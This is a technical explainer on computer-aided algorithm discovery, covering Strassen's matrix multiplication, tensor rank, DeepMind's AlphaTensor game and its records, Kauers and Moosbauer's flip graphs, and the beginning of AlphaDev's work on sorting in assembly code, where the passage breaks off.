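# From AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve: specialised and general AI in algorithm discovery

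## How computers search for algorithms, and what counts as specialised or general

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. Algorithm discovery means using a computer to find a new procedure that is better by a stated measure, such as fewer multiplications or a shorter running time. Between 2022 and 2026, the leading systems became more general. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) for narrow families of problems, and both learned by trial and reward. Its later systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), put a large language model inside a loop that writes, tests and rewrites programs. By the autumn of 2026, general models were proving theorems about the same mathematical objects that AlphaTensor had searched. This change raises the questions of whether general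 models have made the specialised systems redundant, and whether anyone can still build or offer scientific capability without also providing broad general capability.

### Algorithms as things to search for

People were using computers to look for algorithms long before the present AI systems. *Computer-Aided Discovery of a Fast Matrix-Multiplication Algorithm*, an old technical report, takes an approach that still looks modern. It fixes the form that the algorithm must take, works out when two such algorithms are equivalent, describes a search procedure, and gives the new algorithm.

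Computers can search for algorithms because an algorithm can be written down, changed slightly and scored. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) defines a task as a verbal description of the problem and an evaluation function E, which takes an algorithm x and returns a number measuring how well x performs. The searcher has only "black-box" access to E, which means that it can submit a candidate and read the score. It doesn't need a theory of why one candidate beats another. The method can't be used where nobody can write E, as in the search for a good historical explanation.

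Matrix multiplication fits the scheme unusually well. It is also used throughout scientific computing and neural networks, so even small efficiency gains are useful.

### Eight multiplications, then seven

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a 2×2 matrix A by a 2×2 matrix B, the schoolbook method combines each row of A with each column of B:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
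- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

That takes eight multiplications and four additions. For n×n matrices the same method takes n³ multiplications and n²(n−1) additions. The German mathematician Volker Strassen found that 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications. According to Chiantini, Ikenmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I*, he set out in 1968 to prove the standard method optimal, and tried the 2×2 case alone because he expected the general proof to be hard. Bläser (2013) remarks in *Fast Matrix Multiplication* that the standard method looks so natural that a better way is hard to imagine. The table gives Strassen's seven products, with their values when A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

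| Product | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions alone then give the answer:

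- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ = 19
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ = 22
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ = 43
- c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ = 50

The schoolbook method gives the same four numbers. The entry c₁₂ illustrates why the two methods agree in general. Its formula, p₃ + p₅, expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the schoolbook formula.

For a single pair of 2×2 matrices, Strassen's formulas are a poor choice because they save one multiplication but need fourteen extra additions. They become useful when applied recursively to larger matrices. In each of Strassen's products, the entries from A stand to the left of the entries from B, so the formulas still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. One can therefore cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven block products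 the same way. Multiplying two large n×n blocks takes about n³ operations, while adding them takes about n², so replacing a block multiplication with extra block additions reduces the total work once the blocks are large enough.

For matrices with n = 2^k rows, Bläser counts 7^k multiplications and 6(7^k − 4^k) additions or subtractions. Since 7^k equals n^(log₂ 7), and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807, the number of operations grows as n^2.807 instead of n³. By these formulas, recursion all the way down to single numbers takes about 281 million operations at n = 512, more than the schoolbook method's 268 million, but at n = 1,024 it takes 1.97 billion, compared with 2.15 billion for the schoolbook method. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal*, reduced the count by stopping the recursion at blocks of at most a few dozen rows and multiplying those in the ordinary way, which keeps the total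 below 4.7 · n^(log₂ 7).

### Multiplication as a tensor

Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's algorithm*, observe that the recursion is clear enough but that the seven products seem to come out of nowhere. Anyone can verify the products in a few minutes, but finding them is harder. Restating the problem in terms of tensors lets a computer attempt the search.

A tensor here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. The tensor for multiplying 2×2 matrices has size 4×4×4, with one dimension each for the four entries of A, of B and of C. Each cell corresponds to one entry from each matrix. It holds 1 if the product of the entries from A and B is one of the terms added to get the entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

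The simplest kind of tensor, a rank-one tensor, is built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and its cell in position (i, j, k) holds uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ. Each such term corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm. The list u gives the combination of A's entries that forms the left factor, v gives the combination of B's entries that forms the right factor, and w shows which entries of C the product is added to or subtracted from. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's p₅ becomes u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The algorithm adds a₁₁ and a₁₂, multiplies the sum by b₂₂, then subtracts the product from c₁₁ and adds it to c₁₂.

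A tensor decomposition writes the array as a sum of rank-one terms. For 2×2 matrices, the schoolbook method is a decomposition with eight terms and Strassen's algorithm is one with seven. The rank of the tensor is the smallest possible number of terms, and so the fewest multiplications an algorithm of this form can use. The rank for 2×2 is 7, and Jacob (2025) adds in *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* that Strassen's solution is essentially the only one with seven terms. Nobody knows the exact rank for any larger square size. For 3×3, Bläser puts it between 19 and 23.

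This gap in knowledge about 3×3 matrices persists because the search space is enormous and there is no good general method for searching it. Efficient ways of computing the rank of an ordinary two-dimensional matrix are centuries old. But *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced AlphaTensor, points out that the corresponding problem for three-dimensional tensors is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. A proposed decomposition is easy to check by adding up its terms and comparing the cells, and a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check is close to ideal for automated search.

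### From small schemes to the exponent ω

Strassen's recursion works for any starting size. A scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications, without relying on swapping the order of factors, can be applied to blocks, and to blocks within blocks, to multiply N×N matrices. The number of operations then grows as N^(log_n R). Fawzi and colleagues state the rule in this form, and Bläser gives a version for rectangular matrices, where multiplying a k×m matrix by an m×n matrix with R multiplications yields the exponent 3 · log_(kmn) R.

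| Size | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2, schoolbook | 8 | 3 |
| 2×2, Strassen | 7 | 2.807 |
| 3×3, best scheme in Bläser's survey | 23 | 2.854 |
| 3×3, needed to beat Strassen | 21 | 2.771 |
| 4×4, Strassen applied twice | 49 | 2.807 |
| 4×4, one multiplication fewer | 48 | 2.792 |
| 70×70, a scheme that Bläser cites | 143,640 | 2.795 |

A claimed record means little unless it specifies whether the scheme assumes that the order of multiplication does not matter, and which number system it uses. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had already replaced about half of the multiplications with additions, but his method multiplies entries of A by other entries of A, which requires that assumption. The assumption holds for numbers but not for blocks, so the method cannot be used recursively. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same and more terms cancel, so a scheme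 that is valid there may give wrong answers for ordinary numbers.

Mathematicians call the lower limit on the exponent ω, the matrix multiplication exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) defines it as the infimum of all numbers τ for which the rank of n×n multiplication grows no faster than a constant times n^τ. Because ω is an infimum, algorithms can come arbitrarily close to it even if none reaches it. Counting additions as well as multiplications doesn't change ω. The exponent is at least 2 because the product has n² entries, and the schoolbook method shows that it is at most 3.

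Decades of work lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, from Strassen's 2.81 to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the value of the exponent is formalised in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

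This does not end the search for small schemes, because bounding ω and setting records for small sizes are different problems. A record for a small size implies an upper bound on ω, but usually a weak one with no prospect of becoming strong. The rank for 3×3 is at least 19, so no 3×3 scheme can bring the exponent below log₃ 19 ≈ 2.68. Conversely, ω describes growth in the limit, so it places almost no constraint on a particular small size. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper also proves a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n. At n = 3 this gives a lower bound of 6, far below the 19 that mathematicians had already established.

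The techniques differ too, because work on ω can use identities that are only approximately right, with an error that shrinks towards zero. Bläser gives the example of multiplying a 2×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix, which takes 11 multiplications exactly but only 10 approximately. Making the answer exact takes extra work, which recursion on a large enough scale can offset. A scheme for one small size cannot offset it this way.

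The two lines of work also differ in practical value. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) turned OpenAI's upper bound into an explicit algorithm of Strassen's type, which applies a fixed block identity recursively. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. Jacob cites the judgement that programmers almost never implement anything asymptotically faster than Strassen's algorithm. Small schemes have a better chance of being used, but one with fewer multiplications isn't necessarily faster, because on current chips an addition takes about as long as a multiplication, and moving data also takes time.

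### Ways of searching

Before machine learning, people found decompositions by hand, by numerical optimisation and by combinatorial search, usually with their own rules of thumb. The newer systems learn what to try next in two different ways.

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely, instead of learning from examples of correct answers. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, combined this with tree search. Given a position, its neural network outputs a policy, which is a set of probabilities over possible moves, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will turn out. The tree search explores possible continuations, concentrating on those where the policy and value look promising, and then picks a move. Finished games become training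 data for the network, and the improved network makes the next round of search better. To use this method for algorithm discovery, someone must recast the building of an algorithm as a game with moves and a score, as DeepMind did for matrix multiplication with AlphaTensor.

A large language model, by contrast, starts with knowledge of existing code. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of prose and code, including thousands of sorting routines and optimisation tricks, and it can then write programs on request. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search* describes the model as implicitly restricting the search to a learned subset of all possible programs, those it treats as plausible. This excludes an immense number of useless programs, but it may also exclude a good algorithm that looks like nothing a human would write.

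A single request rarely produces a record result, so researchers place the model inside an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, alters the better ones and repeats. Older versions changed programs at random, which usually broke them. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, describes how FunSearch instead used a language model as the "mutation operator" that makes the changes. In the loop set out in *EvoX* (2026), a search strategy picks a parent from a database of the candidates tried so far and selects the type of change to request, such as a small adjustment of parameters or a switch to another family of algorithm. The model writes a new candidate, the evaluator scores it, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The software around the model that runs this loop is called a harness.

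Chance strongly affects the results of such a loop. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) defines the budget of proposals as width, the number of independent runs, multiplied by depth, the number of iterations in each run. Researchers commonly rank methods by the results of one run, sometimes up to three, with a fixed number of iterations. The paper argues that results from a single combination of width and depth are not enough to compare methods, a criticism that applies to many published comparisons.

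Both approaches depend on the evaluator, the program that scores candidates without human judgement. An evaluator can score a tensor decomposition exactly by checking that its terms add up to the right array and counting them. Running time is harder to score because it varies between measurements and between chips. A rule of thumb for packing boxes is harder still, because the evaluator can only test it on sample cases and it may do badly on others. In each case the search selects for high scores, even where the evaluator scores candidates wrongly.

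### Four parts that can each be narrow or broad

A system for discovering algorithms has at least four parts, and each can be specialised or general independently of the others.

| Part | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | Learned from one problem or a narrow family | Learned from broad text and code |
| Search method | Steps that make sense for one problem only | Tree search or evolution, usable wherever there is a score |
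| Representation | A tensor, or a list of machine instructions | Program code or plain language |
| Evaluator | A test for one problem | A proof checker such as Lean, which accepts proofs on any mathematical subject |

AlphaTensor had specialised weights and a specialised representation, but its search method came from board games. AlphaEvolve has general weights and represents solutions in general-purpose code, but it needs an evaluator for each new problem. A report that a general model discovered an algorithm may therefore be accurate about the weights but omit an evaluator that experts wrote for that one problem. The label "specialised system" fits best where people designed the representation, the training and the available actions around a single problem or a narrow family of problems. Researchers also vary the parts of these systems separately. *EvoX* lets the search strategy change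 during a run. *SeaEvo* (2026) observes that most such systems store their progress as programs with a single score attached, and adds descriptions of strategy in ordinary language.

The distinction matters to differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up beneficial or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose that general AI is the dangerous technology and that faster algorithms, new materials and better medicines are the benefits. Proposals to favour narrow AI rest on the hope that narrow systems can deliver those benefits, so that society might advance the science without advancing general AI. That hope is much weaker if the best results need general weights, whatever the other three parts look like. There is also an intermediate case, because an algorithm discovered by a language model is an ordinary program that runs without the model. Its users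 need no access to general AI, but somebody must have built the general model first.

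## AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication as a game (2022)

On 5 October 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a system that searches for matrix multiplication algorithms by playing a single-player game called TensorGame. Each completed game gives a tensor decomposition, and therefore an algorithm, with one multiplication per move. Alhussein Fawzi, who led the work, considers the formulation itself an important contribution in *Better Algorithms through Faster Math* (Communications of the ACM), because the problem at first seems far from the usual settings of machine learning.

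### The rules of TensorGame

At the start the board holds the tensor of the multiplication problem, which for 4×4 matrices has 16×16×16 cells. On each turn the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the program subtracts the rank-one tensor that they define from the board:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Here Sₜ is the board after t moves, and ⊗ is the operation that builds the rank-one tensor. The player tries to bring every cell to zero.

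Each move earns a reward of −1, so a player that clears the board in R moves scores −R. Because a weak player might never clear the board, Fawzi and colleagues stop the game after 125 moves. A player that reaches this limit receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of terms the leftover board would still need. To get the bound, the program cuts the board into flat slices, computes the ordinary matrix rank of each slice, and adds up the ranks. The starting board for 2×2 matrices has four slices of rank 2, which gives a bound of 8, the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method. The penalty ensures that a player never gains by using up its moves, and it distinguishes boards that were nearly cleared from those that were far from it.

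Clearing the board proves the algorithm correct. If subtracting R terms from the starting tensor leaves zero, the tensor is the sum of those terms, and such a sum is a multiplication algorithm. The entries are whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. The mathematician Tammy Kolda complained to Communications of the ACM that the method leads to an algorithm "you can't actually verify". This seems wrong for matrix multiplication, because a decomposition is easy to check, though it remains unclear why the network chose those moves.

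### One move on the 2×2 board

Suppose the player opens with Strassen's p₅, for which u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The move changes four of the 64 cells.

| Cell | Before | Value subtracted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₁ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₁ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Although the board has gone from eight non-zero cells to ten, the cells for c₁₂ now hold a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂, which equals a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂). This is Strassen's p₃, so playing it next clears the remaining cells for c₁₂. Five more moves clear the rest of the board, for a score of −7.

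A player that removes one 1 at a time, without ever adding new nonzero entries to the board, ends up with the schoolbook algorithm and a score of −8. Doing better requires moves that help only later, as in chess or Go.

### What AlphaTensor took from AlphaZero

AlphaTensor's learning method, a tree search guided by a network's policy and value, comes from AlphaZero. AlphaZero lists every legal move, but AlphaTensor's game has far too many to list, so it also uses a later extension called Sampled AlphaZero. In the game for 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers with five permitted values each, which makes 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go.

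The network therefore writes out candidate moves piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, and the search considers a sample of 32 of them. For most of the training it then runs 800 simulated continuations before each real move. In a position s, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π̂(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated result of playing a, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and π̂(s, a) is a's share of the sampled moves. The factor c(s) sets the weight of exploration. The search tries a move early if the network favours it, but the move's exploration bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search turns to other moves unless the results are good.

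Fawzi and colleagues adapted this method in ways that would also suit many other single-player puzzles. TensorGame has no opponent or element of chance, and only the best game matters, so AlphaTensor rates a position by the top quarter of its predicted results instead of the average. Because the order of subtractions does not matter, the search merges sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

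### What DeepMind built for tensors

Much of the rest applies only to this problem or close relatives of it. The network projects the board onto three square grids, one for each pair of the tensor's dimensions, and passes information between them by attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. The design disregards the order of rows and columns in the grids, because reordering the slices of a tensor doesn't change its rank. A general-purpose network would have to learn from data that the order doesn't matter.

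There was also very little data to learn from, since good decompositions are scarce. Decomposing a given tensor is hard, but it is easy to create one with a known decomposition by adding up randomly chosen terms. Fawzi and colleagues made five million tensors this way and trained the network to reproduce their decompositions, alongside its training on real games. The random tensors don't resemble matrix multiplication tensors much, yet the mixture worked far better than either kind of training alone.

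AlphaTensor also varies the coordinates in which the multiplication problem is written. Changing coordinates gives a different-looking board with the same rank, and a solution in any coordinate system translates back into an ordinary algorithm. AlphaTensor plays in about 100,000 randomly generated coordinate systems and needs to succeed in only one. The designers used only coordinate changes that turn whole-number solutions into whole-number solutions.

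The researchers also exploited smaller symmetries. Reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same term, so the training examples always use one standard form. Swapping two moves in a finished game produces another valid training example. During the search, the program randomly reorders each board's rows and columns and flips signs before passing it to the network, then reverses these changes in the network's output.

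Finally, the designers limited in advance the numbers a move may contain to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in ordinary arithmetic, and to 0 and 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. This keeps the results exact and the number of moves finite. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the search can therefore miss efficient algorithms that need other coefficients. AlphaEvolve's later 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications, for example, uses complex numbers.

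To measure what the components contribute, the team repeated the search for 4×4 algorithms in ordinary arithmetic with one component switched off each time.

| Component removed | Fewest multiplications found |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Special handling of the value estimate | 52 |
| Retraining on the best games | 52 |
| Random shuffles of rows, columns and signs | 53 |
| Changes of coordinates | 58 |
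| Learning from its own games | 60 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 |

The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, so AlphaZero without the synthetic demonstrations did not improve on it. The differences between 52 and 53 probably mean little, since the supplement gives a single figure for each variant, but the larger gaps are hard to dismiss.

Training on many sizes at once also helped. An agent trained on every size up to 5×5 found a 4×4 algorithm with 47 multiplications modulo 2, while an agent trained only on 4×4 did not get below 49. The team traced the benefit to two rectangular problems, 3×3 by 3×4 and 3×4 by 4×4. A new agent given solutions to both quickly rediscovered the 47-multiplication algorithm, but solutions to only one of them were not enough.

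DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), describes the system as starting without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. That is accurate, but its designers had given it a great deal of knowledge about tensors. It also used a lot of hardware, training for about a week on 64 cores of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while 1,600 other processes played games to supply training data.

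### The records, and the arithmetic in which they hold

AlphaTensor matched or improved the best known count for every size it trained on, which covered all products of an n×m matrix with an m×p matrix for n, m and p up to 5. It rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and the 23-multiplication scheme for 3×3. The main comparisons with earlier records are these:

| Problem | Arithmetic | Earlier record | AlphaTensor |
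|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 only | 49 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 only | 98 | 96 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 |

The 4×4 result attracted the most attention, because nobody had improved on two rounds of Strassen's method in any arithmetic for half a century. Applied recursively, it gives an exponent of about 2.778, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. But it works only modulo 2, so it computes only whether each entry of the answer is even or odd. The 5×5 record has the same restriction.

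The team tried to remove the restriction by giving each 1 in the schemes a plus or minus sign. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to prove that no choice of signs works for AlphaTensor's 47- or 96-multiplication schemes. Other schemes with the same number of multiplications might still exist in ordinary arithmetic.

The results in ordinary arithmetic are more widely usable, because schemes with whole-number coefficients work in every number system. Cutting 80 multiplications to 76 is a large step for this field, but it doesn't help with very large matrices. By the rule for rectangular schemes, 76 multiplications for 4×5 by 5×5 give an exponent of about 2.821, which is worse than Strassen's. The 5×5 record doesn't beat Strassen's method either, even modulo 2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix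 Multiplication* notes that doing so at that size would take 91 multiplications.

Small schemes also serve as building blocks for medium-sized ones. To multiply two 9×9 matrices, one can split them into blocks according to a 15-multiplication scheme for 2×3 by 3×3 matrices, pad the blocks with zeros, and skip the work the zeros make unnecessary. That leaves six 3×3 products at 23 multiplications each and nine 6×3 by 3×3 products at 40 each, for a total of 498. By trying many such combinations, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 sizes up to 12×12, though AlphaTensor never played the game at sizes that large.

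Mathematicians may find the number of different solutions more interesting than the records. Before AlphaTensor, the only known way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic was to apply Strassen's algorithm twice. AlphaTensor found at least 14,235 others, no two of which are the same algorithm in different coordinates. One of them has slightly better guarantees against rounding error than Strassen's, although AlphaTensor was not rewarded for this, and many of the others have worse guarantees.

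### Matrices with special structure

Any operation that is linear in each of two inputs can be represented by a tensor, so the game extends beyond ordinary matrix multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues used it to find ways of multiplying an n × n skew-symmetric matrix, in which the entry aⱼᵢ is always the negative of aᵢⱼ, by a vector of n numbers. Earlier methods needed about n² multiplications. The researchers spotted a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for n = 3 to 6, then proved that it gives a method for every n using (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications.

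For large n this is about half the earlier number of multiplications, and it is asymptotically optimal. The saving arises because aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ) equals aⱼᵢ(bᵢ − bⱼ), so one multiplication serves both row i and row j. Correcting for the unwanted bᵢ terms takes roughly one more multiplication per row.

In another test the system rediscovered the Fourier transform, a classic tool for this kind of calculation, in a number system with 17 elements. For this, the researchers had to split each move in the game into three, change the network's input and add new penalties to the reward. AlphaTensor was adaptable, but experts redesigned parts of it for each new use, as DeepMind later did for quantum circuits.

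Specialists disagreed about how much AlphaTensor had achieved. The mathematician J. M. Landsberg told Mackenzie (2023), in *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, that it had not advanced scientific knowledge. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had held the record for the exponent ω, called it "a little overhyped" in Quanta Magazine. Landsberg's verdict seems too harsh given the skew-symmetric algorithm, which is a general theorem, and the thousands of new 4×4 schemes. It is fair with respect to ω, since AlphaTensor didn't improve the bound on it.

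### Speed on actual chips

Counting multiplications is only a proxy for speed. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor could not get below 49 multiplications for 4×4, but its many 49-multiplication schemes differ in their additions and in how well they suit a particular chip. The team therefore added a second reward based on measured running time. When a game ended in a correct algorithm, the program compiled it, ran it on the target chip and computed

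b = (time for Strassen's algorithm applied twice) / (time for the new algorithm) − 0.8

The total reward was the usual score plus five times b. The rules of the game stayed the same, and these timings were the only information AlphaTensor received about the hardware.

The test was to multiply two 8,192×8,192 matrices. The algorithm cuts each matrix into sixteen blocks, applies the 4×4 scheme once and leaves the block products to the standard routines. On an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in machine learning, the measured advantage of a single algorithm over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6% across repeated runs, mainly because the chip changes its own clock speed. To account for this, the team timed the two algorithms one after the other and compared the ratios, and retested the most promising candidates on up to 17 machines.

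Fawzi and colleagues summarise the outcome as algorithms 10–20% faster than the commonly used ones on the V100 and on a TPU v2. The baseline matters a good deal here. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives these gains over standard multiplication on the TPU:

| Matrix size | Strassen applied twice | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
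| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

At size 8,192, Strassen's 1969 algorithm could already provide nearly two thirds of the improvement. The rest came from AlphaTensor's algorithms, which use more additions than Strassen's but let the compiler fuse them into fewer separate steps. These gains depend on the hardware, and algorithms tuned for the GPU did less well on the TPU and vice versa. The timings also exclude splitting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that custom code could make these steps take almost no time, but without it the gain is likely to be smaller.

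Fawzi described the hardware results to Communications of the ACM as a proof of concept, which is different from using the algorithms in real systems. Grey Ballard, a computer scientist at Wake Forest University, told Mackenzie in 2023 that he knew of nobody who had implemented them. Part of the reason is that fast algorithms of Strassen's type have larger rounding errors, which puts users off, and the benchmark that ranks supercomputers forbids them, so programmers focus on tuning the standard method.

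### Flip graphs

Three days after the *Nature* paper appeared, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), two mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University Linz, beat one of its records without a neural network. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*, shows how to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications instead of 96. (The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors.) It also presents another 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 that is not equivalent to DeepMind's.

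They explained the method that December. Where AlphaTensor builds each algorithm from nothing, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a complete, correct algorithm and keep altering it without ever making it wrong. The basic alteration, a flip, applies to any two terms that share a factor:

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

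The schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices, for instance, adds a₁₁b₁₁ to c₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ to c₁₂. After a flip, the algorithm adds a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂) to c₁₁, then adds a₁₁b₁₂ to c₁₂ and subtracts it from c₁₁. The answer is the same and still takes two multiplications, but the new factor b₁₁ + b₁₂ may match a factor elsewhere and allow further flips. Occasionally two terms come to share two of their three factors. They then merge into one, which saves a multiplication, and Kauers and Moosbauer call this a reduction. The flip graph is the network of all algorithms for a given size, linked by flips and reductions, and the search is a random walk through it.

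Modulo 2, the schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices is eight steps from Strassen's algorithm. For 3×3, more than 95% of random walks of up to ten million steps reached 23 multiplications, the record since 1976, and none reached 22. For larger sizes, the program keeps a pool of algorithms that use the same number of multiplications. It starts walks from randomly chosen members of the pool until it has collected enough algorithms with one multiplication fewer, then repeats the process from those. The walks work best modulo 2, where there are fewer possible factors, so two terms are more likely to share one. A simple implementation covers a hundred million steps within minutes and uses very little memory.

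With one exception, this procedure matched or beat the best known counts for every size up to 5×5 when it started from the schoolbook method. It lowered 4×4 by 4×5 to 60 multiplications modulo 2. Some of its other schemes carried over to ordinary arithmetic and set new records there, with 62 multiplications for 4×4 by 4×5 and 97 for 5×5. To convert the schemes, Kauers and Moosbauer tried to extend each one from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until they could read off ordinary coefficients. None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 could be extended even to modulo 4. This test allows many more coefficients than DeepMind's changes of sign did, so the result strengthens the suspicion that the count of 47 is specific to arithmetic modulo 2, but does not prove it.

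Deep learning was therefore unnecessary for most of AlphaTensor's records. The exception was 5×5 matrices modulo 2, where walks from the schoolbook method stopped at 97 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 only by starting from AlphaTensor's 96, and from there it took seconds. They also learned from AlphaTensor where to look. They had been developing their search before the *Nature* paper came out, but had not tried 4×4 matrices because they believed that 49 multiplications was unbeatable. After learning that it wasn't, they found a method with 47 in a week of computing from the schoolbook method. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that they could have done it earlier "if somebody had told us that there is something to discover".

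Flip graphs have remained useful since. Kauers and Wood, in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, cite a later 5×5 scheme with 93 multiplications that works in any number system. This success doesn't support the case for general methods, though, because a flip makes sense only for sums of rank-one terms. The method that rivalled AlphaTensor was therefore at least as specialised, and it needed much less computation. However, it has no way to learn from one matrix size to help with another, or to pursue a goal such as running time on a given chip.

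Kauers considers matrix multiplication a poor test of machine learning because it is the kind of combinatorial problem that computer search already handles well. He told Quanta Magazine that the "game changer" would be a qualitatively new algorithmic idea.

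## AlphaDev and sorting in assembly code (2023)

Few of AlphaTensor's multiplication schemes reached working software, but AlphaDev, DeepMind's next system of this kind, produced code that went into a C++ standard library. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev combined individual processor instructions into routines that sort three, four or five numbers.

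### Why short sorts matter

Most sorting of long lists comes down to sorting very short ones. Math Scholar's *DeepMind program discovers new sorting algorithms* (2023) explains quicksort, a popular method that picks one element, moves smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, then treats each side the same way. Once the pieces contain only a few elements, libraries usually switch to a short routine written for that length. Sorting a million numbers can call such routines hundreds of thousands of times.

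AlphaDev writes these routines in assembly code, the language into which a compiler translates C++. Each line is one instruction to the processor, which does most of its work in registers, a small set of storage slots on the chip. AlphaDev uses a subset of the instructions for x86, the processor family of Intel and AMD. Three of them do nearly all the work in a short sort:

- `mov` copies a value from one place to another.
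- `cmp` compares two values and records the result in a flag.
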